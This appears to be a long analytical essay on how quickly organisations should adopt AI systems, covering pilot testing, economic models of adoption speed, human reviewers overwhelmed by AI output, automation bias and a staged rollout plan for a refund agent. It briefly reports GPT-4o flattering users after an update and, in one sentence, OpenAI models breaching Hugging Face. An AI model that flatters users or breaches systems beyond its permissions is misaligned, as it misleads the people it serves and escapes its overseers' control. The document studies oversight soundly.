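An error that users like can be harder to notice than a crash. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the small number of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The rollout took about a day, recognising the problem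 took two more, and restoring the old version took about another 24 hours. A longer trial with the same measurements might have produced only more approval, since users tend to like flattery.

Other faults are too rare for any pilot to detect. To be 95 percent confident that a disaster happens less than once in 100 million decisions, the benefits agency would need 300 million decisions without one, which would take 25 years at full use. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, discuss the same obstacle for self-driving cars, which may need more test miles than is feasible to drive. A slow rollout reduces the chance that such a fault causes a disaster during the early period, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk later.

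Testers can estimate a language model's risks at a scale somewhat larger than that of a pilot. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test question was to draw a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did so once. Most of the probabilities were tiny, but the largest ones grew predictably as the number of questions increased. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to much larger numbers of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader test of forecasts for the riskiest single question, they underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

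These forecasts assume that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test. Extrapolation also can't predict faults that arise because use has grown, such as the weak spots that fraudsters look for once every office has the system. A pilot office isn't always typical, either. It may have volunteered because its staff like new software, or its files may be unusually tidy. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict winter safety, and a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a fleet will operate.

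A fault in a widely used model also reaches many adopters at once. When OpenAI released the flattering update, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If forty agencies buy the same model, the exposure in the formula is the sum of all their decisions, and no agency can control that sum by being careful with its own share. Economists' concern about such "monoculture" predates chatbots. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgments would.

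Buying from different suppliers gives limited protection because their models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random and independent.

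*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations overstate the models' shared weakness, because an unforeseeable event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Still, an agency that keeps a second supplier's model as its fallback should test it on the claims that the first model got wrong.

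One advantage of a shared fault is that any adopter can find it for all the others. If forty agencies report errors to one another, the fault stays undiscovered only until the quickest agency finds it. Without such reports, each agency may have to discover the fault for itself.

Finally, an update can make the evidence from a pilot obsolete. Bishop and colleagues assume in their calculations that neither the system nor its use changes. They still count old evidence after a change if there is a convincing case that the change didn't reduce safety. Making that case is hard with language models. OpenAI's early assessment of the April update was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the flattery. IT leaders interviewed for Murphy's *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (2026) recommend new tests whenever a model changes.

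A slow pilot may not collect enough decisions before the supplier updates the model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. The benefits agency needs three months to collect 30,000 decisions at the 1 percent stage, so if it restarted the count after each update, it would never reach that number. It would have to keep the supplier from changing the model during the pilot, or put more claims through the system and check them faster.

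## Economic models of the best speed of adoption

A rollout can be too slow as well as too fast. Economists have modelled the best speed, with answers ranging from immediate full adoption to a wait of several decades. They differ mainly because they make different assumptions about whether an adopter can reverse the decision, and whether harms are discovered through use or simply with time.

### A choice over two periods

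Suppose a technology is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. At full use it is worth +1 per period if good and −3 if bad. There are two periods, and any work that moves to the technology has to stay there. A pilot on 10 percent of the work reveals by the end of the first period whether the technology is good.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
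| Full use at once | 0.8×1 − 0.2×3 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pilot, then full use only if good | 0.1×0.2 = 0.02 | 0.8×1 − 0.2×0.1×3 = 0.74 | 0.76 |
| No use, then full use without evidence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Full use at once, if use can be reversed | 0.2 | 0.8×1 + 0.2×0 = 0.8 | 1.0 |

The pilot gives up 0.18 in the first period and gains 0.54 in the second, because a bad technology then harms only a tenth of the work. Waiting a period and then adopting without a pilot is the worst choice, because the delay loses a period of use and yields no information.

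If the adopter can go back, full use at once is worth 1.0 and the pilot 0.82, so the case for going slowly depends mainly on irreversibility. Let η be the chance that the adopter turns out to be unable to go back. Full use at once is then worth 1.0 − 0.6η and the pilot 0.82 − 0.06η, so the pilot is better when η is above one third. For a benefits agency, η depends largely on whether it keeps caseworkers who can decide claims without the system. Going back does not undo harm already done, however, so if a bad technology caused a loss of more than 4 per period, the pilot would be better even with easy reversal.

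The pilot is valuable because it leaves the larger decision open. Economists call this option value, and it grows with uncertainty. If a good technology were worth 1.75 per period and a bad one −6, the average would still be 0.2 and full use at once would still be worth 0.4, but the pilot would be worth 1.30.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies this reasoning to a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Deployment earns money immediately, but the installed system captures only part of later improvements in AI. Faster progress can therefore make full deployment today less attractive, even as it makes AI more valuable. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the staff learn is worth more than the pilot costs. Because the model concerns the firm's own profit, it gives some adopters a selfish reason to go slowly, though a weaker one if they can easily switch AI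 systems. The model does not cover harm to anyone outside the firm.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be disastrous. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to the new technology's capabilities. The timing of any disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the new technology. People can therefore learn about the risk by waiting, and each year without a disaster lowers their estimate of the chance that one will come.

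A planner who cares about everyone should adopt in a sector once

gain from use now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. As μ falls and the technology improves, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

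In their illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the adopting sectors are stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The new technology improves either 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the old one. With those numbers, their equation gives the following path:

| Quiet years | Remaining chance of disaster | Sectors that should have adopted (0.6 points faster) | Sectors that should have adopted (1.8 points faster) |
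| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

On the best adoption path, a technology that improves faster takes longer to reach every sector, because its potential damage also grows faster. Its benefits lie further in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little. This holds only where the damage would exceed the benefits. Where the damage is small, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

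These decades are illustrative, not a forecast. They are so long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so adopting it early brings almost no benefit. If it started 20 percent better, adoption would begin after about three years instead of 18, using the same equation and the slower growth rate. Full adoption would still take about 35 years, compared with 43, so the slow pace is mostly due to the risk.

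Private firms adopt AI faster than the planner would because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. A social media platform, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms a democracy. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm counts the square root of the damage, so it counts 2 where society suffers 4. All firms would then adopt within about 30 or 40 years, depending on the growth rate, compared with 43 or 59 under the planner.

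Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order, starting with the most harmful uses. A uniform tax across sectors slows adoption but cannot change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a rule that bars the most harmful sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free to choose. Such a rule can always improve on having no rule, provided the regulator knows roughly which sectors are the most dangerous.

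### Learning by use

In the two-period example, waiting would be worth 0.8, slightly more than the pilot, if time alone revealed whether the technology was good. It is worth 0.2 if people must use the technology to find out. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the case for delay depends on which of these is true.

Gans supposes that the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of work that uses the technology. A 10 percent pilot would then expose a bad technology only one time in ten, and the pilot in the example would be worth 0.27 instead of 0.76. Even full use at once, at 0.4, would be better. The best choice would be to start with two thirds of the work, which is worth 0.47. (The January 2024 manuscript's formula for the best level contains an algebra slip and would give five sixths.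 Two thirds follows from its own payoffs.)

When adopters can reverse their decision, the chance to learn from using a technology is a reason to adopt faster. With the example's payoffs, a one-off decision to adopt makes sense only if the chance of a bad technology is below 25 percent. If full use for one period reveals whether the technology is bad, and the adopter can then stop, adopting makes sense up to a 40 percent chance.

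When adopters cannot go back, the effect of a chance to learn depends on what they would have done without it. An optimist who would have adopted fully starts with only part of the work, and a pessimist who would have refused may do the same. For example, if the technology has a 27 percent chance of being bad, refusing is right when there is nothing to learn, but under Gans's assumption, starting with 45 percent of the work has a small positive value.

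Which assumption fits AI depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests can work well for products such as drugs but miss what happens as people change their behaviour. A short trial of generative AI in schools might show that it makes assessment harder and demotivates students, without revealing what personalised teaching could achieve over several years. But Gans is too pessimistic about pilots when errors are common, because randomly checking decisions in a small pilot can catch such errors within days. His assumption is more plausible for rare faults and for fraud.

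*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that a test on m users has a (m/κ)^α chance of yielding information, where κ is the number of users that makes it certain and α is below 1. A small test is therefore more likely to yield information than its share of κ would suggest. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a test on 2,500 users, a quarter of κ, has a 50% chance. When the risk is uncertain enough and the regulator can withdraw the system later, the best policy in the model is to require a limited test and then approve or withdraw the system.

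Guerreiro and colleagues explain why a tax would not work as well as a cap on users. A developer who believes harm is unlikely expects to pay little under a tax on actual harm, and so releases the system too widely. Limited liability makes this worse, because the developer cannot be made to pay for the largest losses. The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance, but it would have to adjust the charge for each developer's beliefs, which it cannot observe, and developers could pay less by pretending to be worried. A cap works without that knowledge, because developers who are at least as optimistic as the regulator will use the whole allowance.

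Guerreiro and colleagues' result for irreversible releases looks different from the two-period example because they treat such a release as a single decision with no later choice, so a test has no value and the regulator either permits the system or forbids it. In the example, the pilot is irreversible, but the decision about the other 90 percent of the work is still open. An agency that can still hold back adoption in most of its offices resembles the example, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download is closer to the case in their model.

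### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses at each date how widely to use a technology that is either good or bad. Use can rise but never fall. The firm and the regulator both learn more about the technology as use grows and as time passes. Some information may emerge only with both, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for years. The firm may know more than the regulator, who cannot tell what the firm knows or how fast it is learning.

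The firm is also more willing to take risks. If v is society's payoff, the firm's payoff is g(v), where g is an increasing, convex function and g(0) = 0. A firm might bear only a third of the harm or capture an outsized share of the gains.

The regulator can choose from a wide range of taxes, subsidies and caps. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how it would expand use if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. That plan sets a maximum level of use for each date, which depends on what the regulator has learned by then. The firm may not exceed the maximum, but pays nothing for use at or below it. In the two-period example, the maximum starts at 10 percent and rises to 100 percent only if the pilot shows that the technology is good.

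Their first theorem is that no other rule in this range guarantees society a better worst-case outcome, whatever the firm might learn and however much of the harm it ignores. No rule can guarantee more than the value of the regulator's own plan, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case no rule can do better than that plan.

The harder part is showing that the speed limit never delivers less. A firm that stays below the limit may have seen something worrying, or may want to keep the option of staying small in case bad news arrives. Because the firm cares less about harm than the regulator does, any reason strong enough to hold the firm back would also have persuaded the regulator. Most of the proof shows that this still holds when the firm plans several periods ahead.

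In the example, the regulator's plan is worth 0.76, and private knowledge can raise that value. Suppose the firm knows from the start whether the technology is good but bears only a third of the harm. It doesn't adopt a bad technology, and it uses a good one at the permitted 10 percent before expanding fully. Society then gets 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88.

In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when there are finitely many possible levels of use, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace. Other rules can give the same guarantee, but the regulator may later want to change them. For example, a regulator might impose the same limit but pay the firm for reaching it. Once the firm is part of the way there, the regulator would rather cancel the payment, because it tempts a firm with bad news to expand anyway.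 A firm that expects the regulator to change the rule might also stop or continue just to influence the next one.

They then consider the case where delay reduces the harm itself. People might use the time to write laws or develop technical safeguards, which gives a bad technology some chance of becoming good. That chance may shrink as use grows. Both theorems still hold when the regulator plans for this.

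Suppose that in the two-period example a bad technology has an even chance of being fixed after the first period, but only if use stays at or below 10 percent. The pilot is then worth 0.89. Waiting through the first period and then adopting without knowing whether the technology is bad is worth 0.6, compared with 0.4 for full use at once. Delay can therefore be worthwhile even without any learning, provided that someone uses the time to make the technology safer. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models a related reason for a slower pace, society's limited capacity to adjust.

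The speed limit grew out of an earlier model that did not treat time separately. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied a firm that learns only as it develops or deploys a technology further. Under the best rule they found, the firm pays a fixed fee to take part and can then proceed at no further charge up to a hard quota. They compare this to a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets firms try new products within set limits.

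The quota protects against what they call weak optimism. If the firm in the example bears a third of the harm, it gains from continuing as long as the chance of a bad technology is below 50 percent, but society gains only if the chance is below 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, the firm is optimistic enough to continue even though society would be better off if it stopped. A tax that rises steadily with use may not stop such a firm, and in their model the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. If the regulator also learns, the quota should change only in response to the regulator's own beliefs. The 2026 model adds the passage of time, so the changing quota becomes a limit on the speed of adoption.

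### Where the assumptions matter

To limit the speed of adoption, a regulator must be able to measure the level of use. Koh and Sanguanmoo represent this level as a single number, but if the regulator capped only the number of users, an agency could still give the system more tasks, more authority and higher-stakes decisions. The regulator would need to cap those too, or count decisions and give dangerous ones more weight.

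In the model, the regulator learns automatically as AI is used and time passes. In practice, learning depends on checks, and a firm has a reason not to look for problems if it knows that finding them will lower its next limit. The regulator therefore needs its own access to a sample of decisions. Otherwise, it may raise the limit just because nobody has reported a problem.

The assumption that AI use never falls is reasonable for an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers, but much less so for software that a supplier can withdraw overnight. Gans's argument for speed is stronger in the second case, where the benefits and learning lost to a tight limit may outweigh the harm it prevents.

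The theorems also assume that the regulator has the right aims. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant firms may shape regulation in their own interests. Even without lobbying, a ministry that has already budgeted for savings from AI may set the speed limit too high, and an official who is blamed for errors but not for delays may set it too low. Making the limit adaptive does not correct either mistake.

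The rule gives even a well-meaning regulator only a worst-case guarantee. A regulator with good evidence about how a typical firm learns might do better on average with another rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't settle where the limits should be, who should decide or how to enforce them, and their single-firm model leaves out rivals the rule doesn't cover. They also don't claim that AI needs a limit now. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

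### When everyone waits for someone else

With many adopters, each may prefer to let another go first. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, showed that when people can learn from one another's trials, the information becomes a public good and each person has an incentive to free-ride. They also found an opposing incentive to experiment more now, because doing so may encourage others to experiment later, and the first person can learn from their results.

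Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, model consumers who recognise the value of waiting for information. In some settings, giving these consumers more opportunities to learn from others slows both adoption and learning, and leaves them no better off.

In the two-period example, agencies are tempted to wait, because one that runs the pilot gets a payoff of 0.76, while one that waits and copies the result gets 0.8. If all forty agencies wait, each gets 0.2. If they cannot coordinate and each runs a pilot with the same probability, set so that none would gain by changing its decision, the chance that nobody runs one is about 6 percent. That chance rises to 56 percent if checking the pilot's decisions properly lowers the piloting agency's payoff by 0.3.

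A finance ministry can avoid this by choosing one agency to go first, paying for the checks and sharing the results with the others. With these numbers, the ministry would have to pay that agency 0.34 to leave it as well off as one that waits. Each of the other thirty-nine would gain 0.6 compared with adopting without the results, if their claims resemble those in the pilot.

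## Whether human oversight can keep up with adoption

Human oversight falls short when AI use grows faster than people's capacity to check it. The first agency to adopt AI needs people to check its decisions, and only a limited number are able to. A reviewer can read only so many AI outputs a day, and new reviewers need training, while an AI system can double its output in an afternoon.

### When the reviewers run out

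Suppose an agency's ten reviewers can check a total of 1,200 outputs a day, 120 each, and its AI system currently produces 600. If output grows by a fraction g each week, it reaches the reviewers' limit after ln 2 / ln(1+g) weeks, which is about 7 weeks at 10 percent growth and 14 weeks at 5 percent. If training new reviewers takes 12 weeks and the agency starts on the first day, it can keep checking every output at 5 percent growth but not at 10 percent.

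| After 12 weeks | 10 percent growth a week | 5 percent growth a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs a day | 1,883 | 1,078 |
| Unchecked outputs a day | 683 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs a day that take effect | 18 | 4 |

The last row assumes that 2 percent of outputs are wrong and that reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in the outputs they check. On the first day, between two and three wrong outputs would get through. On the faster path, use triples in 12 weeks, but the number of errors that get through rises nearly eightfold because reviewers don't check any outputs beyond their limit.

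The slower path leaves little spare review capacity either. If the experienced reviewers spend a tenth of their time training the new ones, they can check only 1,080 outputs a day, and the system reaches that number just as the training ends. If the agency cuts a quarter of its reviewers, output on the slower path reaches the reviewers' limit in about 8 weeks.

The agency may not notice that it has passed the limit. If the ten reviewers try to cover everything on the faster path, their time per output falls from four minutes to about two and a half, but no queue forms and they still sign off every output.

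Some oversight doesn't have to grow with AI use. A random sample of 1,500 decisions reveals a common fault just as well when a system makes a million decisions a month as when it makes 50,000. But sampling can't stop each individual mistake before it takes effect. An agency that wants to check every disability payment before it goes out needs reviewers in proportion to the number of claims.

### A model of limited adjustment capacity

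The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati models a similar shortage in *Too fast to adjust*, but in retraining rather than review. Workers displaced by AI need instructors, courses and counselling to move to other jobs, and an economy can supply only so much of these each year. The number who complete the move each year is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of displaced workers still trying to move, Z is the most the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which each worker would finish if there were no congestion. When few people are waiting, M is close to ρU, and they barely slow one another down. When many are waiting, M approaches Z, and each extra person lengthens the wait for the others.

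Levy Yeyati sets ρ at 1.26 a year, or an average of nine and a half months per worker. In the reference scenario, the system can handle 2.625 percent of the workforce a year. By the formula, the average would rise to about a year if 1 percent of the workforce were always waiting, and to about two years if 5 percent were.

The model compares two S-curves that end with the same 35 percent of work automated. One takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption, and the other takes 4.4. At its peak, the slower path displaces 2.625 percent of the workforce a year, exactly the system's assumed capacity, while the faster one displaces 8.75 percent. The share of displaced workers who persistently leave the labour force rises from 8.0 percent on the slower path to 26.0 percent on the faster one. Levy Yeyati fitted the model to the 8.0 percent figure, which comes from US survey data,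 so only the 26.0 percent figure is a result.

This model applies to review only by analogy, and its percentages don't carry over. The case for slow adoption is also weaker for review than for retraining. Displacement peaks and then fades, so a retraining system has to handle high demand for only a few years, but an AI system that decides benefit claims keeps producing decisions to review for as long as the agency runs it. If the number of reviewers is fixed, slower adoption only delays the date when they fall behind.

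The analogy is more useful for showing where a slower pace helps most. In the model, the faster path is worthwhile only if AI raises productivity enough to cover that path's extra costs. The required gain is 3.4 percent with twice the reference capacity and 9.0 percent with half of it, but only 7.6 percent with a sixth of it. When capacity is that scarce, many workers leave even on the slower path, so slowing down prevents fewer departures. Likewise, an agency with almost no reviewers would gain little oversight by halving the growth of its AI use.

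### Code review under load

The best evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from programming, where companies keep a record of every change. A programmer normally submits a change to a colleague, who comments on it and approves it before it goes into the shared code. AI has made writing changes much faster.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year, and they roughly doubled it in ten months. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

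| Share of changes that received | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Given the growth in volume, the first row implies that roughly nine times as many changes received no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved without comment about twice as many as before. AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to completion than comparable changes made without AI.

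However, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss outages, defects nobody has noticed yet, and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also set no limit on spending for AI tools, so other companies may have benefited less from them.

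*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 56 percent found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22 percent found it easier. Forty-seven percent said they now more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19 percent said they did so less often. Developers who submit code are also less able to explain their own changes, so reviewers have to work out what a change was for. Only 9 percent of the developers invited took part, and overloaded reviewers may have been keener to respond or too busy to do so.

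*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in public software projects, changes by AI agents are less likely to be reviewed than changes by people, but the share of agent changes that go unreviewed has fallen steadily.

Evidence on how well the resulting software works is mixed. DORA, a Google research group, surveyed nearly 5,000 professionals for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) and found that AI use was associated with faster delivery but also with more releases that need urgent repair. A year earlier, the group had found that AI use was associated with slower delivery as well. In *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), DORA calls the extra checking a "verification tax" and expects a temporary dip in performance while testing and approval catch up, but it doesn't measure how long the dip lasts.

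Companies that sell software tools have published more dramatic numbers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from one of them, Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily completed 98 percent more changes but spent 91 percent longer reviewing them. In a later dataset, described in Faros' *How to use DORA's AI ROI calculator*, monthly incidents rose 57.9 percent and incidents per change rose 242.7 percent. If both figures were calculated from totals, teams would have completed less than half as many changes as before, so the company presumably averaged them in different ways, and neither deserves much weight.

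*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) gives more encouraging figures from CircleCI, a supplier of testing tools. By August 2026, the proportion of shared code that passed its automated tests had recovered from a five-year low. Most teams were still not delivering any faster, because reviewing and integrating changes had not sped up as much as writing them. Teams can run automated tests more often as the volume of code grows, but they can't add experienced reviewers nearly as quickly.

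### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

A reviewer with enough time may still approve a wrong output because of automation bias, the psychological term for excessive trust in machine advice. This bias includes following wrong advice and missing problems that the machine didn't flag.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made an identification, saw advice that sometimes came from an AI system, and could then change their answer. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

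These rates may be too low for an office where reviewers start from the system's draft. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier research that people rely less on an AI system if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. A benefits agency could have reviewers do this on a sample of claims, but doing it on every claim would give up most of the time the system saves.

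Oversight also depends on how much effort a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. A caseworker who can approve a draft with one click but has to write a page to overturn it may be similarly tempted to approve it, especially with a hundred more drafts waiting. Direct evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

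Experienced staff may be less prone to automation bias than the average study participant. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

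Even experts get little practice at catching errors when the system is usually right. If 0.2 percent of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who checks 120 a day will come across an error about once every four days.

### An agency without the staff

At a conference on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). His department had lost staff and contract support while its use of AI was growing.

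Rojas wants agents to have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and would let them run without a person only on well-analysed networks under continuous monitoring. In effect, he would limit the agents' authority instead of checking each action. That can work if any harm an agent could do is small and easy to undo, but a system that refuses disability claims can do serious harm with very few privileges. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

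The Library of Congress has the same shortage, but it adopts AI only as fast as its support staff can handle. Its director of digital strategy, Natalie Buda Smith, said that employees often propose more AI experiments than the library can take on, because each one gets a lot of support. The Department of Agriculture, as Rojas describes it, continues to adopt AI without such support staff.

### Letting AI check AI

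If human reviewers can't keep up, AI might do the checking. Results from He and colleagues' company partly support this, since automated review replaced part of the human review and the share of reversed changes didn't rise. But they also note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers, so a flat reversal rate is weak evidence of how many errors these reviewers miss.

AI review has not clearly reduced the burden on human reviewers. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used it had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This is probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Most users thought it improved the quality and speed of their reviews, but it also produces comments that someone has to read. 89 percent of developers had checked whether an AI comment was valid, and 56 percent had dismissed or flagged unhelpful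 ones.

An AI checker is less useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose two models each decide whether to pay or refuse the same 10,000 claims, and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about four claims, and they will disagree on about 392. People who review only the disagreements will find about 196 of the first model's 200 errors. If the second model instead makes 100 of the same errors as the first, the models will disagree on 200 claims, and reviewers will find 100 of the first model's errors but miss the 100 on which the models agree.

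This is still efficient, since people find half the errors by reading 2 percent of the claims. It becomes dangerous if the agency treats agreement between the models as proof that a decision is correct. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that shared errors are common. *Trusting the Tool* also raises the possibility that an AI model auditing code relies too readily on its own tools, much as people do. The agency can estimate how many errors both models miss by having people decide a random sample of the agreed claims from scratch.

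### When slower adoption adds oversight

The extra weeks help if the agency uses them to become able to check more outputs well or to reduce the number that need checking. In the reviewer example, an agency that starts training on the first day has its new reviewers two weeks before the slower path reaches the existing reviewers' limit. If it waits until the existing reviewers are fully booked, the system will be producing about 2,150 outputs a day when the new ones are ready, and 950 will go unchecked.

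The agency can reduce the load by directing reviewers to the riskiest outputs. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that predicts which AI-written code changes will take the most work to review, before anyone reads them. Reviewing the 20 percent ranked highest by the model would cover 69 percent of the laborious changes. Laborious changes aren't necessarily harmful, though, so the agency would need its own data on which claims go wrong, which a slow start would give it time to collect.

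A slower pace may also protect the training of future reviewers. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62 percent of respondents agreed that reviews now feel less like a chance to mentor the author. If juniors learn less from review, fewer of them will be able to review others' work later.

The time gained by slowing adoption is wasted if reviewer numbers stay fixed, or fall as they did at the Department of Agriculture, and nothing else about the checking improves. It is also wasted if reviewers approve everything, which an agency can test for by putting known errors into the queue. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors in a quiet month and 50 in a busy one, the agency is giving them more than they can check properly, even if they sign off every output on time. It could then hold use steady until the catch rate recovers, and allow the next increase only once it has enough trained reviewers.

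## How companies stage the rollout of AI systems

To pause an AI rollout until its checks catch up, a company must have decided in advance what counts as a failed check and who may stop the rollout. Software companies already have such rules for product changes, and many of them also apply to AI agents.

Imagine an online retailer that wants an AI agent to issue refunds. It receives 40,000 refund requests every four weeks, 24,000 of them for less than $50. Its 40 staff get about 1 percent of decisions wrong, either refusing customers who deserved a refund or paying ones who didn't. The retailer introduces the agent in five stages, with these invented thresholds:

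| Stage | Condition for moving on | What stops the rollout | Rollback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide past requests | At most 30 of 3,000 decisions wrong, and none of 300 known frauds paid | Missing either condition | Nothing to undo |
| Run beside staff, without effect | At most 1 percent wrong over four weeks | The agent tries to use data or tools outside its permissions | Disconnect the agent |
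| Draft decisions for approval | No more errors than staff make without drafts, and staff catch 90 of 100 planted errors | Staff catch fewer than 80 | Turn off the drafts |
| Act alone on 5 percent of refunds under $50 | At most 12 wrong decisions in 1,200 | A 13th wrong decision, or any payment to the wrong person | Send new requests to staff and reopen the agent's decisions |
| Widen in steps | At most 1 percent wrong at each step | A higher error rate, or any payment to the wrong person | Return to the previous step |

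The head of customer service decides whether to start each new stage. The finance department counts the errors, because the team that built the AI agent has an incentive to overlook some. Any shift supervisor can stop the agent, but only the head of customer service can restart it.

### From old requests to real payments

First, the agent decides old requests without seeing the outcomes. The retailer must also remove anything staff added to the file later, such as a note that the missing parcel had turned up. Otherwise the agent could look accurate because it relied on information that came too late to be useful, as Epic's sepsis tool did. When the agent disagrees with the recorded decision, senior staff decide the request again, because the original decision may have been wrong.

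Next, the agent decides live requests, but it can't pay anyone and staff can't see its answers. Live requests include new products, new scams and that week's warehouse errors. When the agent and staff disagree, senior staff settle the case without knowing which answer came from the agent. They also check a random sample of the requests on which the agent and staff agreed. The retailer can end this test without customers noticing. But because the agent never replies to customers, the test can't show how they would respond to it, such as whether a fraudster would try a second story.

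In the third stage, ten of the forty staff see the agent's draft decisions and approve, change or reject them. The retailer plants errors in the drafts to check that the ten still read them, and compares the ten with the thirty who work without drafts. If the retailer turns the drafts off, the ten can still decide requests as they did a few weeks earlier.

In the fourth stage, the agent starts paying customers without approval. It handles a random 5 percent of requests under $50, and staff check every decision within a day. The payment software enforces the $50 limit, so the agent could pay out at most $60,000 even if it approved all 1,200 requests.

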